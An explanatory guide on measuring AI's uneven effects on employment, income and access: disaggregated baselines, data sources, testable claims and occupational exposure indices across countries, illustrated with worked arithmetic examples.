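# Building disaggregated statistical baselines for tracking AI's uneven social impacts

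## What a statistical baseline is and why averages hide uneven effects

A statistical baseline is a set of measurements of a population taken before a change, for comparison with measurements taken afterwards. Statistical offices have kept such series on jobs, wages and schooling for decades, mostly without any particular change in mind, and these can now be used to study the effects of artificial intelligence. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. Governments want to know whether the technology is putting some people out of work, raising the incomes of others or not reaching some at all. Answering these questions requires a comparison over time, and the answers may differ between a law graduate in London and a maize farmer in Malawi.

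### The basic terms

Measuring employment requires deciding what counts as employment. An indicator is a statistic with a fixed definition, population and period, used to represent something one wants to track. One common indicator is the employment-to-population ratio, the share of working-age people who have work. According to Our World in Data's *Employment-to-population ratio* (2025), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work or self-employment in the reference period, typically a week. A freelance typist whose orders fall from forty hours a week to three therefore still counts as employed, and the ratio does not reflect the loss.

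The working-age population is the ratio's denominator, and countries define it differently. The ILO harmonises it to everyone aged 15 and older. The *Glossary* of Botswana's labour market observatory (LMO) uses ages 15 to 64. If 600 of 1,000 people aged 15 to 64 work, and 20 of 100 older people do, the employment rate is 60% by Botswana's definition and about 56% by the ILO's. An analyst who took the baseline from the first series and the follow-up from the second would find a fall of nearly four points even if employment had not changed.

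Disaggregation means reporting a statistic separately for groups, such as regions, ages or genders. Crossing two or more breakdowns produces cells, for example women under 30 in the capital region. The number of cells grows quickly. Two genders, five age bands and ten regions already make a hundred cells, and a survey needs enough respondents in each.

### An average that stays still

Suppose that young women make up a quarter of a country's adults, and that their employment rate falls from 40% to 34% while everyone else's rises from 60% to 62%. Out of every 1,000 adults, 250 are young women, and the number of them employed drops from 100 to 85. Among the other 750, the number employed rises from 450 to 465. The total stays at 550, so the national employment rate stays at 55%.

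If each group's share of the population stays the same, the change in the national rate is the sum of each group's change multiplied by its share. In this example, that is 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × (+2), which is zero. A small gain in a large group can therefore offset a large loss in a small group, leaving the average unchanged.

Breaking the data down by age or sex alone shows only part of what happened. Suppose young women, older women, young men and older men each make up a quarter of adults, and the figure for each of the last three groups rises from 60% to 62%.

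| Group | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Women | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| Men | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Younger adults | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| Older adults | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Young women | 40% | 34% | −6 |
| Each of the other three cells | 60% | 62% | +2 |

If a statistical office published results by gender and by age, but never by both together, it would report a third of the true fall. Readers might also conclude that older women and young men had lost work, when both groups had gained.

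Changes in group sizes can also make an average misleading. If the two employment rates had stayed at 40% and 60% while young women grew from 25% to 30% of adults, the national rate would have dropped to 54% even though neither group's chances of having a job had changed.

Without the "before" column, an analyst would find young women 28 points behind everyone else and could not tell that 20 of those points were there already. The baseline shows that the gap grew by 8 points, but it doesn't show why. A garment factory may have closed that year, for example.

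Real data may already show a pattern like this. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports that aggregate employment figures show little immediate displacement. The UN panel cites research in which American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative employment decline of roughly 15%. Both can be true, because a decline in such a narrow group barely changes a national total. The panel compares the American result with Danish data that show effects near zero, and interprets the difference as evidence that institutions shape the technology's effects. That is plausible, though differences in data and methods could also explain why the results differ.

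### Where the numbers come from

Household surveys question a sample of homes and use the answers to estimate figures for the whole population. A labour force survey is a regular official household survey that records who works, in what job and for how many hours. Because the sample comes from the whole population, it can include people whom no employer or tax office has on file. *Better Data for Better Lives* (2026), a World Bank conference on survey methods, calls household surveys indispensable for representative data in low- and middle-income countries, but acknowledges that their quality and timeliness need work. Surveys also cover only the questions on the form, where space is short. In 2025, household-statistics experts convened by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, backed further work on AI questions but worried about lengthening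 an already long questionnaire (ITU, 2025).

A census tries to count everyone, so it is the one source that can describe very small groups, down to the residents of a single district. It also supplies the population totals that survey statisticians use to weight their samples. Most countries hold a census about every ten years and ask few questions about work. A census from 2020 or 2021 can show who lived where before generative AI spread, but the next one will come too late to follow the change as it happens.

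Governments collect administrative records, such as tax returns, social insurance contributions and school enrolments, in the course of their ordinary work. These records can be monthly and close to complete for the people they cover, which lets researchers study subgroups that a survey would have too few respondents to describe. But they cover only registered people, so they mostly miss informal employment, meaning work without the legal or social protection that usually comes with a formal job. Where most people work informally, a payroll register has detailed information on only a minority of workers.

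Usage telemetry consists of the records that software automatically produces about how people use it. It is continuous and enormous, and it captures what people did instead of what they remember doing. But each company's telemetry covers only its own products, and accounts rarely include reliable information about age or gender. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that AI producers share no standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and that no provider publishes a user total comparable across platforms. Developers also can't track the use of open models that people download and run themselves. Outsiders can measure some usage through web traffic. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD paper, uses data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb to compare chatbot use across countries and demographic groups.

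### Access, use, exposure and effect

Public discussion often treats four quantities as one. Access to AI means that a person could use it because they have a connection, a device, and a service they can afford in a language they read. Use means that the person actually uses AI. Occupational exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do or change an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. Researchers make this estimate by scoring the tasks, without observing the workers. An effect is a difference that AI has made to someone's life, such as a lost job or a higher wage.

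The UN panel offers a chain that helps to keep these apart:

technology → access → adoption → diffusion → economic outcomes

Technology defines what is possible. Access, through infrastructure and online services, determines who could use it, but the panel stresses that access alone creates no economic value. Adoption means fitting AI into how an organisation produces things and makes decisions. It requires skills, usable data and reorganised processes, and cost, uncertainty or resistance can stall it. Diffusion is the uneven spread of adoption across firms, sectors and countries, and it shapes the final outcomes, including productivity and jobs.

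An inference can fail at each arrow. ITU (2026) estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries use the internet. These access figures put a rough ceiling on how many people can use online AI tools, but they don't measure how many do or whether they are better off. Similarly, a high exposure score for clerks describes clerical tasks, so the score can be high in a town where no office has bought the software and there is no use or effect.

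The panel designed its chain for firms and economies, and it has a gap when applied to individuals, because AI can affect people who neither have access to it nor use it. A translator who has never used a chatbot can lose clients who use one instead. A study that looked for effects only among AI users would miss that translator or, worse, put them in the unaffected comparison group. This is a reason for baselines on employment and income to cover everyone, including people who are offline.

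### Which baselines can still be recovered

The public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a convenient dividing line for generative AI. Analysts can still reconstruct most of the employment picture before that date wherever a country ran labour force surveys and kept the individual records. Those records list each respondent's age, gender, region and occupation, so analysts can calculate employment for combinations of these groups that were not published at the time. A baseline covering several years is better than one covering a single year, because the pandemic distorted 2020 and 2021.

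International tables can look complete even where no survey took place. The ILO's modelled series runs without a break from 1991 because models fill in the missing years. If a country ran no survey in 2021, its figure for young women that year is a model's estimate rather than a record of their actual situation. In the notes that accompany Our World in Data's *Employment-to-population ratio* (2026), the ILO cautions that these imputed values are not based on national data, are highly uncertain and should not be used to compare or rank countries.

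Internet access figures have a milder version of the problem. Giga, an initiative to connect schools to the internet, quotes ITU's 2025 edition as putting internet use in low-income countries at 23%. The 2026 edition puts it at 32%. Growth of nine points in a year is probably wrong, because ITU revises its earlier estimates whenever it gets better data. For example, it raised its estimate of the number of people online worldwide in 2025 from 6 billion to 6.1 billion. It is safer to compare figures for both years from the same edition.

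Baseline data on AI use are mostly missing. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence through household surveys* (2025) states that household surveys "rarely collect" such data. Its annex compares questions from nine sources, the dated ones from 2022 to 2025. Seven are national surveys from Austria, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, South Korea, Slovenia and the United Kingdom, none of which is a low-income country. The questions also differ. Austria asked whether people had ever used generative tools, the United Kingdom asked about the past month, and the UN Development Programme asked about the past twelve months. All of them can capture only conscious use, since people cannot report an AI feature they did not notice.

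Latvia shows how much a single missing year would cost. Its statistics office, in Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026), reports that 58.2% of the country's internet users used AI in 2026, which is 23.1 points more than in 2025. Among those aged 16 to 24 the share went from 72.7% to 91.3%, and among those aged 65 to 74 from 5.7% to 18.4%. The gap between young and old therefore widened from 67 points to about 73. Measured as a ratio it shrank, from nearly thirteen to one down to five to one. Which of these matters more is open to argument, but a country that first asked in 2026 could not have the argument at all. (The figures leave out Latvians who are not online, so they overstate use in the population as a whole.)

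A missing baseline can be partly reconstructed. Interviewers can ask people when they first used a chatbot, although people remember such things poorly. Companies may still hold old logs, and a developer could count its 2023 accounts by country, though it could hardly break them down by age, gender or type of job. A claim such as "AI use among rural women rose faster than among rural men after 2022" needs a starting point, and if nobody in the country collected that data at the time, no later survey can supply it.

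### The UN panel on the state of the evidence

The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity (United Nations press release, 2026). Its report reflects broad agreement among them, though individual members do not necessarily endorse every sentence. A fuller report is due in 2027.

The panel finds that evidence on AI's economic effects is skewed towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. Most of it comes from the United States and Europe, from uses of AI in English and from digital tasks that are easy to measure. This is the panel's expert reading of the literature, illustrated with a few cases. The International Monetary Fund found lower job exposure and weaker digital readiness in emerging and developing economies. The ILO and the World Bank found that exposure in Latin America was highest among urban, educated workers in formal jobs. The panel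 warns that policy based on existing studies may not fit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

The Latin American result does not show that everyone else is safe. Exposure scores describe a worker's own tasks, so a street vendor with a low score could still lose income if the office workers who buy lunch from her lose their jobs. Finding out whether this happens requires income data on informal workers from before and after such job losses. The panel says that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects.

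It also predicts that AI's economic and social effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give those systems additional access for measurement. Updates such as a new survey question or a larger sample in poor regions produce data only from the day they start. Developers' records are the only source that might cover the earlier years, when no survey included questions about AI, provided the companies have kept them.

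## Turning a claim about AI's effects into indicators

The claim being checked determines which old measurements are worth recovering, and most public claims about AI and jobs are too vague to check. The magazine The Argument points out that if the American tech sector lost 57,000 jobs in a year, that would not mean AI coding agents had displaced 57,000 software developers. Tech companies also employ accountants and recruiters, and they cut staff for many reasons. A testable claim specifies the outcome, the population, a comparison group, the period, the size of the change and the use of AI that supposedly caused it.

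Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, come close to this standard. They use records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. They find that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in less exposed ones. Anyone with the same records could show this to be wrong. The choice of population matters, because the same data contain no evidence of economy-wide displacement and no comparable gap among experienced workers. The only element missing is AI use, which payroll records don't capture, so the comparison relies on estimates of exposure.

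### Rewriting the example claim

The example from here on comes from an invented low-income country, where a newspaper reports that "AI is cutting clerical jobs among women under 30 in the capital region". A version that data could refute might read:

> Between 2022 and 2026, the share of women aged 15 to 29 in the capital region whose main job is clerical fell to at least 10% below the level it would have reached had it changed at the same rate as the share working in shops. This happened because employers in the region began using generative AI for typing, data entry and customer correspondence.

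The outcome is a share because a count of clerks can mislead in a growing city. Suppose the region had 400,000 women under 30 in 2022, of whom 20,000 were clerks. If it has 470,000 in 2026 and still 20,000 clerks among them, the share has fallen from 5.0% to 4.3% even though the number of clerks hasn't changed. "Clerical" also needs a definition. The ILO's standard classification of occupations has a group for clerical support workers, which includes secretaries, bank tellers and call-centre staff as well as typists. "In the capital region" could refer to where women live, which household surveys record, or to where their employer is, which payroll registers record. The two differ wherever many people commute.

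The comparison with shop work removes changes that affect both kinds of job, such as population growth or a recession. Say the clerical share falls from 5.0% to 4.2% while the shop share falls from 10.0% to 9.6%. The shop share has fallen by 4%, so the clerical share would be 4.8% if it had fallen at the same rate. The actual 4.2% is 12.5% below that, so the first sentence of the claim holds.

Shops are an imperfect comparison, though, because former clerks may take jobs in them. If 1,000 of 10,000 clerks lose their jobs and 500 of them join 10,000 shop workers, clerical employment falls by 10%, but it ends up 14% below where it would have been had it kept pace with shop employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that American comparisons of more and less exposed occupations can exaggerate losses in the same way.

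Comparing whole calendar years avoids mistaking the yearly arrival of school leavers for a trend, and nearly all of 2022 came before ChatGPT's release. The 10% threshold is a judgement about how large a fall would matter. Without a threshold, a weak survey can seem to settle the question. If the estimated shortfall is 4% and the margin of error is 3 points, the plausible range is 1% to 7%, which is below the threshold and refutes the claim. With a margin of 10 points, the same estimate is compatible with anything from no shortfall to a 14% shortfall. The margin depends largely on how many young female clerks the survey reaches.

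Meng and Chen found this problem in American research that reports no clear relative decline in employment. Workers in the United States say that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. In the extreme case, employers would turn all of that saved time into lower employment. Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by Yale University's Budget Lab and expressed the result as, roughly, the proportional loss of employment per unit of working time spent with AI. The data are consistent with values up to 0.39 on this scale, so they can't exclude the extreme case, which comes to 0.36. Finding no clear decline is therefore much weaker than finding no decline, even though the calculation assumes, among other things, that every occupation responds to AI in the same way.

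The second sentence of the claim, about AI use, is the hardest to measure. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that datasets on firms' AI measure different things, such as whether firms invent AI or use it, and can therefore lead to different conclusions. Small changes in the wording of survey questions also matter. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI "in the production of goods and services" and started asking about AI in any business function. The reported share of firms using AI rose from 10% to 17%, according to Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*.

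In the example country, some clerks might type up records for an insurance company abroad. If that company buys an AI tool and ends the contract, the clerks lose their jobs to AI even though no employer in the capital has used AI. The claim as worded would then be false, and a second claim about foreign clients would be needed. A household survey would not show which claim is right, since a dismissed clerk may not know why the work ended. Goldschlag considers surveys of workers poorly suited to asking why employers hire or lay off workers, so evidence on the cause has to come from employers or their clients.

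### Indicators for jobs, income and access

The table lists indicators for the example claim and for similar claims about income and access. The breakdowns are rough guides for a low-income country whose household surveys cover perhaps 10,000 homes.

| Area | Indicator | Usual source | Breakdowns it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Share of people with a clerical job | Labour force survey; census | Survey: gender and broad age band nationally, or region alone. Census: all of these crossed, about once a decade |
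| Employment | Weekly hours worked | Labour force survey | Gender, broad age band or region, among people in work |
| Employment | New hires | Payroll or social insurance records | Age, gender and region crossed, for registered workers only |
| Employment | Job vacancies | Online advertisements; employer surveys | Occupation and city, but not the age or gender of the person hired |
| Income | Wages | Labour force survey; payroll records | Gender, age or broad occupation, for employees only |
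| Income | Self-employment earnings | Household survey with questions on family businesses | Gender or region, with wide margins of error |
| Income | Household consumption | Household budget survey | Region, or urban and rural areas, but not individuals |
| Access | Internet use in the past three months | Household survey on digital technology | Gender, age band, or urban and rural areas |
| Access | Smartphone ownership | Household survey on digital technology | The same, if interviewers ask about each person |

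Far larger surveys have similar limits. The Current Population Survey, the main American household survey on work, covers more than 65,000 households a month, but Goldschlag still judges it inappropriate for studying workers aged 22 to 25 in a single occupation such as programming. The example claim is about women of a particular age, region and occupation, so an ordinary quarterly survey will probably include only a handful of them.

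### Levels or flows

Hiring and departures are flows, and they usually change before the number of clerks in work, which is a level. Suppose there are 10,000 clerks, with 200 joining and 200 leaving every month. If employers halve their hiring and departures stay the same, hiring is down 50% after one month, but the number of clerks is down only 1% after one month and 6% after six. This delay matters more for a group defined by age, such as clerks under 30, because some of its members turn 30 every month and only new entrants can replace them.

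Employment levels can also stay the same while people lose their jobs. A bank that dismisses 300 clerks and hires 300 other people has the same headcount as before. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) cautions that net employment cannot show gross displacement, since departures, hours and wages may all change while headcount does not.

The share of job losses that comes from reduced hiring may depend on what AI costs. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rose most, by 9.2 percentage points, when AI cost as much as a human worker, and the rise came entirely from reduced hiring, with no layoffs. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, layoffs caused more of the job losses than reduced hiring did. A simulation cannot show which situation a real country is in, so it is safer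 to track both hiring and layoffs.

The evidence from actual workplaces leans towards slower hiring, but is mixed. Meng and Chen cite one study that found slower hiring of young workers across industries, another that found slower hiring of junior workers within firms, and a third that found a positive association for entry-level hiring.

Flows are harder to measure than levels because they involve fewer people. A survey of 100 of the 10,000 clerks would include two who had started in the past month, and a drop from two to one could easily be due to chance. Payroll and social insurance records avoid this problem because they include every registered hire. A reasonable compromise is to use the survey for levels and the records for early warning, though the records cover only formal jobs.

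### Individual or household income

Testing a claim about women's incomes requires earnings recorded for each person. Suppose a young clerk who earned 100 a month loses her job, and her brother takes on extra work that brings in another 100. Her income falls to zero, but a budget survey would record no loss because the household's income has not changed. Consumption figures have the same weakness, since statisticians usually divide a household's total among its members and so give the sister and brother the same amount.

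Household figures are still useful because they show whether families absorb a loss of earnings or cut back on food and school fees. Consumption is also often easier to record than earnings where incomes are irregular and informal. Ideally, a survey collects individual earnings and household consumption from the same homes, so analysts can see who lost earnings and what happened to the rest of the household.

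Average individual wages can rise even when nobody gets a raise. If five clerks earn 100 and five earn 60, the average is 80. If their employer dismisses the five who earn 60, the average rises to 100. A higher average can also reflect real gains. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI's effects in developing economies, cites field evidence that an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15% on average, with larger gains for less experienced and lower-skilled staff. To tell these cases apart, analysts need to follow the same people over time or at least publish the number of earners next to their average pay. They should also count the earnings of former clerks who now sell phone credit on the street, since those women still count as employed under the one-hour rule.

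### Single or crossed breakdowns

In the example, separate tables by age and by gender would understate a fall confined to young women, because one combines them with young men and the other with older women. To test the claim, the statistical office needs to estimate young women's employment in clerical and shop jobs in the capital region, but it doesn't need to publish every possible combination of categories. To have enough interviews for each estimate, it can use broad age bands, pool four quarters of data and interview extra households in the capital.

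Naming the cell in advance also guards against false alarms. If an analyst tests a hundred cells in which nothing has changed, with the usual 5% error rate, they should expect about five to show an apparent change. If one of those is young women in the capital, a newspaper could report the change as real. The same finding is much more convincing if the analyst wrote down the claim before looking at the data.

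### The Brussels workshop's four priorities

Europe has far better data than the example country, and experts there have started to rank what to watch. In June 2026 the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute brought economists, civil servants and civil society groups to Brussels to inform a proposal for EU-wide monitoring. Goodger and Wierzbicka, who work for the two organisers, report four top priorities:

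- changes in vacancies for junior jobs
- AI exposure and adoption across occupations
- changes in firms' structure attributable to AI
- the labour share of GDP, meaning the part of national income that goes to workers

Participants warned that even these four differ greatly in how reliable their sources are and how firmly one can attribute a change to AI. Much of the data is inaccurate or scattered across public and private bodies. Several participants also complained that figures are misrepresented, a problem that Goodger and Wierzbicka say a recent critical review also discusses. People treat a job's exposure as its risk of displacement, and they take firms' AI spending and expectations at face value without checking adoption or economic gains.

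Some makers of exposure indices also worry that their indices will be read as displacement forecasts. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which measures where AI could plausibly halve the time a task takes at equal quality, calls this the main ethical risk of such an index.

The workshop focused on European economies. Where most work is informal, exposure is the easiest of the four to produce, because analysts can attach existing scores to the occupations recorded in any labour force survey. But those scores may fit badly. The most widely cited set uses American job descriptions, and *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks and the degree of formality differ substantially between regions.

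Adoption needs its own survey questions because exposure is a poor substitute for it. In a model in *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026), exposure explained only 14% of the variation in observed adoption between occupations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes adoption data by occupation as scarce, particularly outside the United States.

A country with national accounts can also calculate its labour share, but the result depends heavily on how statisticians split self-employment income between labour and capital. A market trader's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her stall and stock, and no record separates the two. Suppose wages make up 20% of GDP and self-employment income makes up 50%. If statisticians count half of self-employment income as labour income, the labour share is 45%. If they count two thirds, it is 53%. A change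 in method could therefore hide any effect of AI. The labour share is also a single national figure, so it would not show what happens to young women in the capital.

Changes in firms' structure probably can't be measured. Many informal businesses consist of one person, so they have no junior grades to remove. In larger firms, someone would have to establish that AI caused the reorganisation. India has many big formal employers, yet *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) finds comparatively little rigorous research, as opposed to employer and vendor reports, on which skills firms there are automating.

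Junior vacancies are the most relevant of the four to the example, and tracking them is partly feasible. Banks, ministries and telephone companies in the capital may advertise clerical posts, so researchers could count the advertisements each month and perhaps recover old ones from newspapers and job sites. They would miss jobs filled through relatives and acquaintances, as informal jobs often are. They would also need to separate junior posts from the rest. For instance, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that American postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the previous year, but this does not show whether beginners were getting the jobs.

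The labour force survey offers a substitute that includes informal work. Interviewers can ask everyone with a job when they started it and whether it is their first. A year of pooled answers gives a rough hiring rate for young women. Any country that asked these questions in 2022 already has the baseline.

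## Using occupational exposure scores to decide whom to watch

The claim about young female clerks came from a newspaper. A statistical office planning a baseline usually has no such claim, so it has to guess which groups AI might affect and interview enough people from each in advance. Offices usually base this guess on occupational exposure scores. This requires only published scores and figures on who holds which job, not data on AI use.

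### How researchers build an index

Researchers start with a list of the tasks in each occupation. Most use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of American jobs. The ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, instead built their 2025 index on a Polish list of nearly 30,000 tasks, which matches the ILO's international classification of occupations.

The next step is to score each task by the extent to which AI could do it. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for the ILO–NASK index. 1,640 workers judged a sample of 2,861 tasks, experts reviewed their judgements, and the researchers trained a model on the results to score the remaining tasks. The scores are therefore informed opinion about what was technically feasible at the time.

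Averaging the task scores gives a score for the occupation, but it doesn't show how much the task scores vary. A job with one task at 0.9 and another at 0.1 has the same average as a job with two tasks at 0.5, but in the first job, AI might take over one task and leave the other to the worker. The ILO–NASK index therefore uses both the average and the spread of the task scores to sort occupations into "not exposed", "minimal exposure" and four rising levels of exposure called gradients. Jobs in gradients 1 and 2 mix tasks that AI could do with tasks it couldn't, so researchers expect AI mainly to assist the worker (augmentation). In gradients 3 and 4, AI could do more of the job, so replacement (automation) is more plausible.

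The last step is to weight the occupation scores by how many people in a group hold each job:

group's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the group in the occupation × the occupation's score)

Suppose the example country has only three occupations, with four tasks each.

| Occupation | Task scores | Occupation score | Per 100 working women | Per 100 working men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
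| Shop worker | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 40 | 20 |
| Farmer | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1 | 50 | 76 |

Women's exposure is 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.23. The same sum for men gives 0.16. The whole gap comes from differences in the jobs women and men hold, because every clerk gets a score of 0.6 regardless of gender. If female clerks mostly type and male clerks mostly supervise, the index doesn't capture that difference. Exposure by age or region is calculated the same way and has the same weakness.

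Many studies report the share of workers above a cutoff instead of an average. With a cutoff of 0.5, 10% of women and 4% of men are in exposed jobs. Lowering the cutoff to 0.25 adds shop workers and raises the figures to 50% and 24%, even though the work is the same. Farmers account for nearly half of the men's average (0.076 of 0.16) because there are so many of them, although AI could do very little of their work.

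### Exposure in 135 countries

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint ILO and World Bank study, is the broadest application of the ILO–NASK index. It covers 135 countries with 67% of world employment, including 20 low-income countries but not China. The study combines the index with individual survey records for about 50 of these countries and with published employment tables for the rest. Where a country's tables showed only broad occupational groups, the study uses average scores from a similar country with better data, matched on job mix, internet use, region, income and population.

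About 32% of workers in high-income countries hold jobs exposed to AI, compared with about 15% in low-income countries. In an earlier ILO model, these shares were 34% and 11%, so the low-income estimate is sensitive to how researchers fill gaps in the employment data. Most of the difference between rich and poor countries comes from jobs at risk of automation, particularly clerical ones. Jobs that AI could augment are spread more evenly between them.

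Working women are more likely than working men to hold jobs at risk of automation (gradients 3 and 4). In high-income countries, 17% of working women and about 11% of working men hold such jobs. In upper-middle-income countries, the figures are 10% and 6%. Younger workers there are also more exposed than older ones, with 10.4% of those aged 16 to 35 in these jobs and 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65. In low-income countries, the share is below 3% for both women and men, so a survey of 10,000 workers in such a country would include fewer than 300 people in these jobs, before any breakdown by age or region.

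Average exposure is low in low-income countries, but 32.5% of college graduates there hold exposed jobs, close to the 37.7% in high-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that AI could remove office jobs in poorer countries before many people can hold them. Such jobs helped women enter paid work in today's rich countries. A baseline of current clerks would miss this loss, because the people affected would be school leavers who never became clerks. Tracking it requires data on what young people do after leaving education.

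### Adjusting for internet access

Exposure scores don't account for whether workers have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore split exposed workers in 49 countries into those with and without it. For 32 of the surveys, they had actual answers about access. For the others, they used a model that predicts access from a person's characteristics and country. Where they could check the model, it classified 83% of people correctly.

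In Mali, 12% of workers hold jobs exposed to AI, but only a tenth of them have internet access, so just 1.2% of the workforce is both exposed and online. Shop sales assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all of them are online in Poland, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. Across the countries in this part of the study, people without internet access hold 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could augment. The true gap is probably larger, since many low-income countries lack good data.

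Workers at risk of automation are much more likely to have internet access. In low-income countries, 13.2% of college graduates are in gradients 3 and 4, and 72% of that group have internet access. The paper concludes that poorer countries may experience disruption sooner than productivity gains.

Electricity is a more basic limit. In *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) estimate that about 41% of workers in the low-income countries they studied had no electricity at home. They estimated access where surveys didn't ask about it and assumed that access at home resembles access at work.

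These adjustments help show who could benefit from using AI. They are less suitable for deciding who might lose work, because AI can displace offline workers as well. An office that stopped watching offline workers could miss some of the people AI affects most. Work for foreign clients is also vulnerable. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study of a large online labour marketplace where the number of service jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by an average of 39% after ChatGPT's launch.

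### When one job title covers different work

A secretary in one country may draft reports on a computer while a secretary in another stamps forms and carries files, but standard exposure indices give both the same score. To see how much such differences matter, Gmyrek and colleagues used two surveys that asked workers in 46 countries what they do at work. They used the OECD's PIAAC for 31 middle- and high-income countries and the World Bank's STEP for 15 low- and middle-income ones.

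They compared computer use, routine manual work, analytical work such as reading and problem-solving, and work with other people. In jobs with the same exposure level, workers in middle-income countries did less analytical and more manual work than those in high-income countries. The researchers then estimated how exposure scores relate to these four kinds of work across all 46 countries and used the result to predict a new score for each occupation in each country. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. Standard scores therefore probably overstate exposure in poorer countries.

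The size of the overstatement is much less certain. STEP covers only urban areas, its data come from 2012 to 2016, and the comparison by income group stops at lower-middle-income countries. Many STEP respondents also skipped questions (an average of 38% for those about reading), so the researchers predicted analytical work from answers about computer use. As a result, someone who didn't use a computer would almost automatically get a low score for analysis. An earlier study found that such predictions correlate strongly with workers' direct answers. However, offices in Accra or Colombo have probably acquired many computers since 2013.

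### Why estimates for low-income countries differ

Other studies give very different numbers for poor countries. Demombynes and colleagues combined labour force surveys of about 3 million workers in 25 countries with an American index published before ChatGPT. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to label 18,797 American job tasks separately for each of 124 countries. Murugan and colleagues applied the ILO–NASK scores to employment data from 141 economies.

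| Study | Poorer countries | Richer countries | Technology | Does a job's score vary by country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek and colleagues | 15% of workers in exposed jobs | 32% | Generative AI | Only in the task adjustment |
| Demombynes and colleagues | Average score of 37 out of 100 | About 62 | AI before ChatGPT | No |
| Garg and colleagues | 12% of tasks | 55% | All automation, including robots and ordinary software | Yes, through its tasks |
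| Murugan and colleagues | Average score of 0.14 in Burundi, the lowest | 0.37 in Luxembourg, the highest | Generative AI | No |

Much of the disagreement disappears once the units are clear. The score of 37 in the World Bank's 25-country study is a position on a scale that runs from dancers at 0 to financial managers at 100, with bus drivers at about 50. It doesn't mean AI could do 37% of the work. The same study puts 12% of workers in low-income countries in its highest exposure band. That figure isn't directly comparable with the ILO and World Bank's 15%, because the cutoffs are different and the 25 countries include only four low-income ones.

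Burundi's score of 0.14 could also mislead a reader who took it as a sign of moderate exposure to chatbots. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69% of the score, through the same arithmetic as the farmers in the three-job example.

The atlas reports low exposure in poor countries mainly because the model rated each task under local conditions. The same task could count as automatable in Germany but not in South Sudan, where only 3.3% of tasks did. The atlas also counts tasks exposed to older technology, which raises reported exposure proportionally more in poor countries. AI is central to roughly 35% of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and more than 70% in high-income ones. Counting only these tasks would reduce exposure from 12% to about 4% in low-income countries and from 55% to about 39% in high-income ones. The headline figures also give every task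 equal weight, whether almost nobody in South Sudan performs it or it occupies half the workforce.

The atlas is the only one of these studies to build local conditions into every task score, but it's hard to say how accurately the model represents them. In 75% of cases, a second model given no country context agreed with the first on whether a task was exposed. The atlas's national figures for AI's role correlate at 0.90 with an International Monetary Fund index of readiness for AI, but the correlation falls to 0.42 after controlling for national income. The model's labels may partly reflect a generalization that poor countries automate less. They are better treated as hypotheses to check with a survey than as data on South Sudanese workplaces.

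The studies agree on how countries rank by exposure. When Murugan and colleagues replaced the ILO–NASK scores with two American sets, the order barely changed (rank correlations of 0.99). All three sets give a job the same score in every country, so this agreement shows that the mix of jobs drives the ranking, not that the scores fit poor countries. The share of workers in white-collar jobs alone explains 91% of the variation in national exposure, so a country without exposure scores could roughly estimate its exposure by counting its white-collar workers.

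The pattern is less uniform for gender. Murugan and colleagues find women more exposed in 126 of 138 countries. India and Pakistan are among the exceptions because so many working women there farm or work in household businesses. In the atlas, women in the typical country are more exposed to labour-replacing automation when the researchers weight by occupation, but the gap is small when they weight by industry. Occupation is the better guide for choosing whom to interview, because an industry includes very different jobs, such as a bank's cleaners and tellers. In India, a national average for women would obscure the exposure of those who work in offices.

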